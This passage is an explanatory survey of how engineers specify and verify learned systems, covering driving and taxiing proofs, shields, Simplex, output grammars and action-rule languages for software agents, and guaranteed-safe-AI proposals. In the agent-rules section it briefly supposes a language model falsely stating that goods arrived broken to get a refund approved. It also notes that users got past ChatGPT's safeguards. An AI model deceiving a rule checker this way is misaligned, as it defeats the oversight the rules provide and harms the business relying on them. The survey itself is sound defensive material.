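Their example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, writes the core of this requirement in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic:

G (dist(ego vehicle, env object) > Δ)

- G stands for "globally" and means that the part in brackets must hold at every moment of the drive.
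- dist is the distance between two things.
- The ego vehicle is the car under test, and env object is any object in its environment.
- Δ (delta) is a fixed number of metres.

The condition about moving takes one more symbol, →, which means "if … then":

G (speed > 0 → dist(ego vehicle, env object) > Δ)

Without this condition, a parked car would violate the requirement whenever somebody walked past it.

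Neither formula mentions pixels or the network's output, so an engineer can write them without defining a pedestrian. They are easy to check in a simulator, which tracks the position of every object. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) sets Δ to 5 metres and uses a version of the logic that also gives a margin, which here is the smallest value of dist − 5 during the drive. If the car's closest distance to an obstacle is 7 metres, the margin is 2, and if it is 4 metres, the margin is −1. A search program can look for drives with ever smaller margins until it finds a negative one, which is a violation.

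The requirement is incomplete, because a car that never moves satisfies it. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a braking formula that rules out such a car. Under this formula, the car must never hit the stopped vehicle ahead, and after two seconds it must be at most 3.5 metres away from it.

Proving an end-to-end specification requires a model of the car's surroundings, and Seshia and colleagues warn that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. If the model allows too much, the verifier reports collisions that could never happen. For example, if pedestrians can appear from nowhere one metre in front of a fast car, every braking system fails. Engineers also have to train and test the detector, and the end-to-end specification doesn't define what the detector itself must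 do.

### Which mistakes matter

Dreossi and colleagues narrow this down by simulating the braking system with two imaginary detectors, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. They rule out situations where the car stays safe even with the wrong detector, because mistakes there are unlikely to matter, and situations where it crashes even with the perfect one, because a better detector won't help. A second program searches for misclassified images only in the remaining situations, where the perfect detector prevents a violation and the wrong one doesn't. The simulator then checks whether each mistake leads to a violation.

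Seshia shows two images that the same network misclassified in this experiment. One mistake was harmless and the other was a hazard, although both count equally in an accuracy score. The method can find failures, but it can't prove that there are none.

Timing matters as well as place. Suppose a detector misses an object in 10% of frames, and the car gets into trouble if it misses the object five times in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability that any given five frames are all misses is

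0.1⁵ = 0.00001

But the low sun or the parked van that hid a pedestrian in one frame is usually still there in the next. Suppose a miss is followed by another miss 90% of the time, with the overall rate still at 10%. The probability is then

0.1 · 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.066

which is more than 6,000 times as high. If 99% of misses are followed by another, it is 0.096, close to the limit of 10%. All three detectors have the same average accuracy, so a requirement on average accuracy can't tell them apart.

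Simulations of a car following another vehicle support this. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting the other vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) makes the similar point that overestimating a distance in one frame should make an overestimate in the next more likely.

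A useful requirement on the detector therefore has to limit runs of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes one system approaching a stopped car. The tracking software, which remembers earlier detections, loses the car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. The requirement can also ignore harmless misses of distant objects, as the safety argument in *The missing link* (2021) does.

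A requirement on how often a detector must be right needs to state which frames it covers. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) suggests that a detector might have to classify an object correctly in at least four out of five frames. This forbids two misses in a row if it applies to every five consecutive frames, but if it is an average over the whole drive, it lets the detector fail continuously for a fifth of the drive.

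### Deriving the requirement for TaxiNet

For simple systems, a program can calculate what the network has to get right. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers. It looks at a camera image and estimates how many metres the aircraft is from the centre line and how many degrees it points away from it. An ordinary controller then steers. The whole system must meet two requirements:

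- The aircraft stays within 8 metres of the centre line.
- It never points more than 35 degrees away from the line.

The program computes the weakest assumption about the network under which the system is safe. "Weakest" means that the assumption forbids nothing unnecessarily, so a network satisfies it exactly when the system with that network is safe. In outline, the calculation works as follows:

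1. Divide the positions into left, centre and right, and the headings into left, straight and right. This gives nine combinations.
2. Model how the controller reacts to each estimate and how the aircraft then moves.
3. Remove the camera and the network, and allow any estimate at any time, however wrong.
4. Mark every state that breaks one of the two requirements, and every state from which the aircraft can reach such a state before the next estimate arrives.
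5. Forbid the estimates that lead to a marked state.

Suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and also points right. It has to turn left now, and the controller turns left for only three of the nine possible estimates. The derived requirement is therefore

if the true state is (right, right), then the estimate is (right, right), (right, straight) or (centre, right)

where each pair gives the position and then the heading. The network may get the position or the heading wrong, as long as the aircraft still turns left.

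This requirement is much easier to meet than a demand for correct answers. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured a version of TaxiNet on 11,108 images, and their model treats the network's errors in position and heading as independent. Based on those measurements and that assumption, the estimate in this situation is exactly right only about 31% of the time but satisfies the derived requirement about 74% of the time. The remaining 26% is still far too high, because in the model each of those estimates immediately breaks one of the two requirements.

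The derived requirement is a partial specification for a learned function, and deriving it didn't require describing a taxiway in pixels. But it covers every image the camera could take from a given position, and the researchers consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets it. They suggest using it for testing and training, where each image comes with the aircraft's true position.

During operation the true position is unknown, so they also computed a stricter assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. The calculation also worked with a finer division into 303 possible estimates, and took 82 seconds in that case. A runtime monitor can check the assumption, and in the model an aircraft with this monitor never broke either requirement. However, the probability that TaxiNet violates the assumption approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps taxiing, so the monitor will eventually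 have to intervene, though later if the network is more accurate.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the aircraft. In the coarsest version, a single turn can move the aircraft across a third of the taxiway, but a real aircraft doesn't move in such jumps.

### Bright and dark taxiways

Since TaxiNet can't always satisfy the assumption, the next question is how often the whole system fails. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) replaces the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. For each true state, the table lists how often TaxiNet gave each estimate on a set of labelled images. The table, the controller and the aircraft's movements together form a model from which a program can calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line.

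Earlier work on TaxiNet had used one table for all images. Watson and colleagues made separate tables for bright and dark images, because TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright ones and only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, with a probability of at least 90%:

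| Light during the 40 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| One table for all images | 0.307 |

The single table implies that the light can change at random at every step. This is the same mistake as treating a detector's misses as independent, and the resulting 0.307 is wrong for both a sunny afternoon and a dark evening. The separate tables fix this for lighting but not for other lasting causes of error. Within each condition, the model still draws a new estimate at every step, so it doesn't represent a patch of glare that causes the network to err ten times in a row.

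The method works for networks of any size because it doesn't depend on their internal structure. Watson and colleagues also applied it to a simulated model racing car that senses the track with a laser scanner. Under comparable starting conditions, the worst-case probability of failure was 0.069 for four right-hand bends and 0.338 for four left-hand bends. A designer could accept the car for clockwise circuits and require more work on its left turns.

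### Replacing the camera with a generator

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) takes the other approach, which keeps the network in the proof and replaces the camera. The paper studies a similar task, keeping a small aircraft on a runway, with a much smaller network that receives greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels.

They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce runway images instead of defining which pixel values show a runway. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to generate images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. Here, the generator receives the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. They trained the GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator.

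Connecting the generator to the steering network gives a combined network with only four inputs, which existing verifiers can handle. The proof then proceeds in steps:

1. Divide all positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to bound the steering angles that the combined network can produce.
3. Calculate which cells the aircraft could reach next with those angles.
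4. Repeat, and check whether any path leads off the runway.

The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. If the error is at most 10 degrees at the start, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, and in many of these cases the aircraft probably can't avoid leaving the runway. At the taxi speed of 5 metres per second, an aircraft pointing 30 degrees outwards moves towards the edge at 2.5 metres per second, so if it starts one metre from the edge, it has about 0.4 seconds to turn.

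This proof covers persistent errors because it allows the two extra inputs to take any values in their range at every step, including the same bad values each time. But it covers only images that the generator can produce. The training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the extra inputs because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits.

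The distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce shows how much the generator leaves out. Calculating it revealed that one generator had learned to draw only the gaps between the centre-line dashes. A proof based on that generator would have been valid but almost irrelevant to a real runway. The measurement can't detect what is missing from the training images themselves.

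The derived assumption applies to any camera, weather and network, but nobody has shown that TaxiNet satisfies it. The proof with the generator covers a particular network completely, but only in artificial surroundings.

### Larger systems

Geng and colleagues have since applied the generator method to emergency braking with larger images (96 × 96 greyscale, from a driving simulator). They argue that the extra inputs of a GAN harm verification. These inputs have no physical meaning, so engineers have to choose wide limits for them, and the verifier then has to cover many images that no camera would take. Their generator has no such inputs and produces exactly one image for each state. In the braking example, this made the calculated range of safety margins about a quarter as wide as with a GAN. However, with only one image per state, the generator cannot represent changes in light or weather.

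*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) restores the variation in a form that engineers can interpret. The generator's extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. The paper also combines several proof methods. The one that works backwards from the collision settled the most cells in the greyscale test.

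Their car approaches a stationary obstacle, and its camera delivers 32 × 32 pixels 20 times a second. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells:

| Images and method | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, best earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new generator and method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

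Nearly all the undecided colour cells are ones the program had not yet analysed. A failure isn't necessarily caused by the network, because the car in this model can decelerate at no more than 7.93 m/s². From 20 m/s, it needs about 25 metres to stop, whatever the camera detects.

For the colour test, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original distance-estimating network with a simpler one. In about ten GPU-hours, their method proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and only 10 with the original. But the original's average error was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the simpler network. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

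These are the largest camera-based loops discussed here, but they are still far simpler than a car driving in traffic. There is one stationary obstacle, and all the images come from a simulator. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

### Can the car check its own assumptions?

End-to-end specification arguably replaces one hard definition with another. It avoids having to define which pixels show a pedestrian, which nobody could do, but it requires defining which images a street can produce. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) confirms that there is no established way to model the range of real images a system might receive. The proofs above use a learned generator instead.

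Seshia and colleagues reply that engineers should look for assumptions about the surroundings that guarantee the requirement and that the car can check while it drives. If an assumption fails, the car can at least detect that the proof no longer applies. They accept that these assumptions may have to be stricter than necessary, because the weakest ones may be too hard to check.

How well this works depends on the assumption. Suppose a braking proof assumes that the car drives at no more than 50 kilometres per hour and that the road has a certain minimum grip. The car can measure its speed and estimate the grip from its wheels. But if the proof also assumes that the detector never misses a nearby pedestrian five times in a row, checking this would require information about pedestrians the detector missed. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of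 safety researchers, names this lack of ground truth as the main limit of runtime monitoring. A radar or another independent sensor can sometimes supply the missing information, but it also makes mistakes.

Engineers can also test an assumption against data before relying on it. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes measuring how well the assumptions behind a proof hold, and tries this on two small control tasks. The result still depends on which data the engineers collect. With only bright images of the taxiway, Watson and colleagues would have calculated a failure probability of 0.030 and seen no sign of the 0.551 they found in the dark.

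## Checks at run time: shields, output grammars and action rules

An engineer who cannot specify a learned function can still limit what the system does with its output. Suppose a neural network f proposes a speed for a delivery van, and one line of ordinary code passes the smaller of f(x) and 50 to the motor. Then

for all f and all x: min(f(x), 50) ≤ 50

This holds for every network, including a badly trained one, so nobody has to examine the weights to prove it.

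A run-time check needs a condition that the system can observe and evaluate in time, and a safe action to take when the condition fails. Both are easy to find for the van, because the code can read the proposed speed and replace it with a lower one. They are often harder to find in other systems. For example, half of the practitioners Heyn and colleagues interviewed could not say what should trigger their monitors.

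### How a shield finds the safe actions

Checking only the present state can be too late. In an example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. A shield is a program that lets an action through only if the system can still obey its safety rule afterwards, whatever the surroundings do. The paper brought shields into reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

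One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw between 0 and 1. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. In temporal logic, where G again means "at every moment" and X means "one second later", most of the rule reads

G (level > 0) and G (level < 100) and G ((open and X closed) → (XX closed and XXX closed))

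A fourth part imposes the same delay after the valve opens. If the system breaks such a rule, it does so at a definite moment. A shield of this kind cannot enforce "the tank will eventually be full", because no finite record of the system's behaviour can show that this rule was broken.

To compute the shield, a program treats the problem as a game between the valve controller and the surroundings, which choose the inflow and outflow within the stated ranges:

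1. List the combinations of water level, valve position and time since the valve last moved.
2. Mark every combination that breaks the rule.
3. Mark every combination from which the surroundings can force the tank into a marked one, whatever the controller does.
4. Repeat step 3 until no new marks appear.
5. Allow an action only if it is certain to lead to an unmarked combination.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield does not let the valve open above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds. At 94 litres, this could add 6 litres and fill the tank. After the valve closes, users can draw up to 3 litres before it can open again, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

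If the learner chooses a forbidden action, the shield substitutes an allowed one. The learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first allowed one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, given its model of the surroundings, the shield always has an action to offer and never forbids one unnecessarily. The shield has to stay in place after training because the learner may still choose unsafe actions.

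In a simulated drive around a block, a learner with a shield never hit a wall, while one without was still crashing at the end of the experiment. Computing the shield took two seconds.

The guarantee no longer holds if the model of the surroundings is wrong. Suppose a faulty valve adds 3 litres per second, which the model rules out. Any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the controller in the game, so the shield then allows every action, just when an engineer would want an alarm.

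### A shield for braking

The same method works for a car that must not hit a stationary obstacle. If the car travels at speed v, brakes at a, and has a delay of t before the brakes act, its stopping distance is

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

At 20 m/s, with 5 m/s² of braking and a 1-second delay, the stopping distance d is 20 + 40 = 60 metres. The safe states are those in which the obstacle is farther away than d.

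Suppose the shield makes one decision per second, and the obstacle is 85 metres ahead. The driving model's first choice is to accelerate to 22 m/s over the next second, and its second choice is to keep the car's current speed.

- Accelerating would use up 21 metres and leave 64. From 22 m/s the car needs 70.4 metres to stop, so the shield forbids it.
- Keeping the speed would use up 20 metres and leave 65. The car needs 60, so the shield allows it.

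A second later, keeping the speed would leave only 45 metres. The shield therefore brakes, and the car stops 5 metres before the obstacle.

The calculation does not depend on how the driving model works, but it does depend on the distance to the obstacle, which may come from a learned detector. Suppose the detector overestimates every distance by 20 metres. When the obstacle is really 65 metres away, the shield receives 85 and lets the car keep its speed. One second later the shield applies the brakes, but the car is then 45 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 12 m/s.

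The engineer could add a safety margin of 20 metres. But the proof would then depend on the detector never overestimating the distance to an obstacle by more than 20 metres. This is a requirement on a learned function, like the assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues derived for TaxiNet. No margin helps if the detector misses the obstacle. The shield also has to account for the road's grip, since halving the deceleration to 2.5 m/s² increases the stopping distance to 100 metres.

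Alshiekh and colleagues did not face this problem in their experiments. When they trained a model to play the submarine game Seaquest, the model received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator.

### Simplex: switching to a backup controller

The older Simplex architecture transfers control to another program instead of correcting single actions. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the primary controller can be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot. A monitor switches to a backup controller when it detects imminent danger. In Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup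 is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

The main difficulty is switching early enough for the backup to prevent an accident, but not so early that the primary controller hardly gets used. One solution is to calculate, during the drive, every position the car could reach in the near future. The monitor switches if any of these positions overlaps with an obstacle or with a position another car could reach. The calculation has to finish in time for the monitor to use the result, which limits how far into the future it can extend.

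The backup can be much simpler than the primary controller because it doesn't have to do the same job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on Simplex and calls this asymmetry fundamental to the design. In traditional Simplex, the backup keeps control permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it after it proposes something unsafe.

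Engineers traditionally prove in advance that the backup is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace this proof with run-time checks, so the backup can also be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks provably kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

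Some situations have no safe fallback. A car can usually brake to a stop, but stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous.

### Output grammars for language models

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one. Before the program picks, constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break a required format. A JSON schema often defines this format by listing the fields of a record and the type of each value, much like the schema for the loan table.

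Suppose a schema requires the field "approved" to be true or false. The model has written the name of the field and gives the next token a 60% chance of being "yes", 30% of being "true" and 10% of being "false". The program sets the probability of "yes" to zero and rescales the others to 75% and 25%. The value will now have the right type, but the schema does not determine whether "true" or "false" is correct.

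OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how to extend this to a whole record. A program converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text, and checks it after each token to find which tokens may come next. Preparing a new schema typically took less than ten seconds, but complex ones took up to a minute. On OpenAI's own test, a model trained to follow schemas complied 93% of the time, and constrained decoding raised this to 100%. A record can still be incomplete if the model reaches its length limit.

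The 100% applies only to the schemas in that test. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected almost 10,000 schemas from real software and tested six tools. The table shows the percentage of schemas that each of five tools accepted, and the percentage for which it produced a valid record:

| Tool | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | Schemas with 100–500 fields: accepted | Schemas with 100–500 fields: valid |
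|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 | 90 | 100 | 13 |
| Guidance | 98 | 96 | 60 | 41 |
| Llamacpp | 98 | 95 | 61 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 | 93 | 69 | 28 |
| Outlines | 99 | 95 | 47 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 89 | 9 | 9 |

OpenAI's tool rejected most of the large schemas but produced valid records for all those it accepted. Its results are not directly comparable with the other tools' results, because it ran on OpenAI's own model and the others ran on a small Llama model.

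Outlines often timed out. Other tools enforced a weaker rule than the schema states, so the checkers themselves did not fully implement their specification. In an official test suite with 45 categories of schema features, XGrammar allowed invalid records in 38 categories and Guidance in one.

Constrained decoding can save time. On the function-call schemas, the model took 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints, 30.3 with Outlines, and 6.4 with Guidance, which fills in some of the text itself instead of having the model generate it.

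### Valid records with false values

A valid record can contain a claim that its source doesn't support. If the model writes a customer's age as 34 when her letter gives it as 43, the loan schema still accepts the record. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid record that calls someone an "American country music artist" when the source supports only "country music artist".

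In a test of 21 models on extracting facts from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, GPT-5.4 had the best overall score. It followed the schema in 99.3% of cases, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference answers, and only 46.9% of its records were entirely correct. Some mismatches were harmless. For example, the scoring treats "United States" as wrong where the reference answer is "American". The models ran with little or no reasoning, and newer ones may do better.

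A format constraint can also cause errors. Geng and colleagues describe a model about to write "89,000" where the format allows only digits. The tool blocks the comma, and the model writes an extra zero, producing 890000. In their experiments, however, constraints slightly improved accuracy, for example from 80.1% to 83.8% on school mathematics problems with Guidance. Singh and colleagues cite earlier research that found format constraints made reasoning worse, so the effect probably depends on the task and the prompt.

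The schema also needs a way to mark missing information, such as the value "unknown". Otherwise, if it requires an age and the letter doesn't give one, the model has to make up a number. OpenAI added a separate field for refusals, so that a model can decline an unsafe request without filling in the schema.

### Rules for the actions of software agents

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a payment service or a computer terminal. A correctly formatted payment can still go to the wrong person, so agents also need rules about which actions to allow. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for such rules. One of their examples is

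```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before any transfer, the program checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, it pauses and asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the language model reconsider.

They tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. The first received 750 risky programming instructions and tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of these, but the researchers inspected them and judged 58 harmless, so about one flag in six interrupted acceptable work. Most of the 89 unflagged programs didn't contain the intended risk.

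The second agent controlled a household robot. Rules cut the share of hazardous tasks it carried out from as much as 79% in a category to zero in all ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule allows the robot to pour liquid only onto listed objects, such as houseplants, so it also blocks harmless pouring onto objects that nobody listed.

The third agent drove a car and obeyed the rules in all eight test scenarios. One of its rules applies when the vehicle ahead is less than 10 metres away. Unlike a shield, this rule doesn't calculate whether the car can still stop. At 20 m/s the car needs far more than 10 metres to stop, so its own planning software has to brake earlier if the vehicle ahead is stationary.

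Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while the programming and household agents ran for 10 to 25 seconds per task. Asking the user adds a delay that depends on how quickly the user answers.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some were too crude. One banned all pouring, even to water plants, and another made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

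### Cedar and the analysis of rules

In March 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, released a similar product to all customers (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, which checks them against rules written in a language called Cedar. The gateway allows a call only if at least one "permit" rule covers it and no "forbid" rule does. For example, if one rule permits refunds below $500 and another forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, the gateway refuses a $300 refund on a 100-day-old order.

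Cedar has no loops, so every check always finishes, usually in time proportional to the size of the input. This simplicity also lets a program analyse the rules themselves. In one example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a shop gives bulk discounts on everything except limited editions. An engineer then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The analysis detects that the new rules permit more than the old ones. It can also find rules that never apply, such as one requiring a customer to have both gold and platinum status.

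The analysis can't determine whether the company meant to write $500 or $50. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents another rule system for agents, warns that rules can give consistent decisions without being correct or complete.

Cedar also excludes stateful operations, so the $500 limit applies to each refund separately. An agent could issue ten refunds of $499 unless another program supplied Cedar with the running total. *Sapien* (2026) instead checks each call along with all earlier calls, so it can enforce rules such as "no payment before approval". It also accepts conditions in ordinary language and has a language model judge them, but that judgement is again a learned function without a complete specification.

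### Facts, delays and refusals

An agent's rule is only as reliable as the facts it uses. In the shop example, the customer's status comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, while the number of items comes from the model's own tool call. Taking the number of items from the model is acceptable because the rule checks the order that the shop will process. But if a rule permits refunds for broken goods, the model could get a refund approved by falsely stating that the goods arrived broken. *NOMOS* (2026) therefore takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, although the user can still lie.

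The NOMOS checks take microseconds. The paper compares them with a method that has a language model read the whole conversation before each call that changes a record. That method made simulated customer-service sessions take 74% longer.

When a check fails, refusing the call is often safe, because the agent can ask the user or try something else. But if an agent cancels a customer's flight and a rule then blocks the replacement booking, the customer is left without a flight. The system should therefore check both steps before carrying out the first.

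Studies disagree about how such checks affect the agent's work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that they can help an agent complete more tasks, because a forbidden action may change a database so that the task becomes impossible to finish. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested airline and shop rules on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. Where agents tried to break these rules, enforcement improved compliance without reducing task success. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from its own checks on the same benchmark. The results may differ because a check changes the outcome only when the agent attempts something forbidden, which a well-behaved agent may rarely do.

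## General-purpose language models: what has been proposed and proved

A general-purpose language model is harder to specify than a pedestrian detector, which has a single task, even if nobody can define that task in pixels. The language model may debug a program for one user and give medical advice to the next, so engineers cannot list everything it has to get right. Output grammars and action rules restrict the form of its answers and the tools it may use, but they hardly limit what it tells people. To get stronger guarantees, researchers have tried to model the world the system acts on, analyse the model's weights, and verify the ordinary software around the model.

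### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing cannot give enough confidence in powerful AI systems. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also become unreliable when a system's environment changes. For example, a self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, until other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

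Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

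Seshia, one of the co-authors, had used this scheme of E, Φ and a verifier for cars. The new requirement is that the world model must cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and it should err on the side of caution. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof.

Suppose a language model plans which power stations will run, and the grid draws on stored energy when supply falls short. In a very simple version, the three components could contain the following:

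- World model: under the proposed plan, the store gains one unit of energy each hour with a probability of at least 60%, and otherwise loses one. It is too large to fill up.
- Safety specification: the probability that the store ever runs out is at most 0.1%.
- Verifier: a program that checks a certificate, here the function V(x) = (2/3)ˣ, where x is the number of units in the store.

V is never negative, and it equals 1 when the store is empty. Its average value also never rises from one hour to the next. In the worst case that the world model allows,

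0.6 · (2/3)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.4 · (2/3)ˣ⁻¹ = (2/3)ˣ

The probability of ever running out is then at most the starting value of V, by a standard theorem. With 20 units in the store, that value is (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%, so the plan meets the specification. Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale. Finding one can be hard, but the verifier only has to check these few conditions, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system found it.

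The certificate depends on the 60% figure. If the true probability is 50%, the store is certain to run out eventually, even though the proof contains no mistake.

An actual world model would have to derive that figure from the weather, demand and equipment failures. The specification is even harder to write for a general-purpose model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a system never take an action that harms a person. Specifying this requires formal definitions of harm and causation, and they accept that neither is easy to write, although theoretical proposals exist. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications, and letting the public deliberate about how much risk is acceptable.

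### The dispute over world models

Critics object that a proof covers the symbols in a world model, not the world. Suppose a language model designs DNA sequences and a machine synthesises them. To prove that no sequence will harm anyone, researchers would need a model of how arbitrary DNA acts in a human body and detailed data about the bodies concerned, and nobody has either. For a chatbot, the world model would also have to predict what readers do with each answer. Critics add that AI systems capable of building such models may arrive too late to prevent the dangers the models are meant to guard against.

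Defenders reply that engineers do not have to predict nature. They can design a system so that the claim they need is easy to prove. A biosafety board could approve a list of sequences, and the specification would then be

for all s: if the machine synthesises s, then s is on the approved list

This formula contains no biological terms. Engineers could prove that the program controlling the machine satisfies it, whatever instructions the language model sends. Defenders call such a program a gatekeeper.

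The reply works for the synthesiser, but it leaves the biological question to the board, which has to judge each sequence without a proof. The list also excludes every new sequence, and designing new ones may be the reason for using the language model. The proof also doesn't cover someone who opens the machine and bypasses its software, unless the engineers model the hardware too. For a chatbot, no board could approve every possible answer in advance.

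### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder in the United Kingdom, has backed this approach with £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. In a programme thesis from May 2026, his successor explains how the aims have changed (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

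In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a strand of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expects ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The strand's £18 million went to the tools instead. According to Ammann, an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

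According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. That part of the programme was based on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be false. ARIA has instead given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

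Work on world models continues in the programme's tool-building part, which is due to end with the rest of the programme in late 2027. Its researchers are designing languages in which people and AI systems can write world models, specifications and certificates. Ammann's example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For the power grid, this could mean that the model's plan must not make a blackout more likely than keeping the current schedule would. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active project that develops supermartingale certificates for temporal logic. Another, on quantitative logic for verified machine learning, is led by people who also worked on Vehicle and on the logic behind its newer loss functions.

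### Proofs about a small transformer

A proof about the model itself has to start from its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) attempted this for the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. Gross and colleagues reasoned that someone who understands the algorithm should be able to write a short proof that the network performs well.

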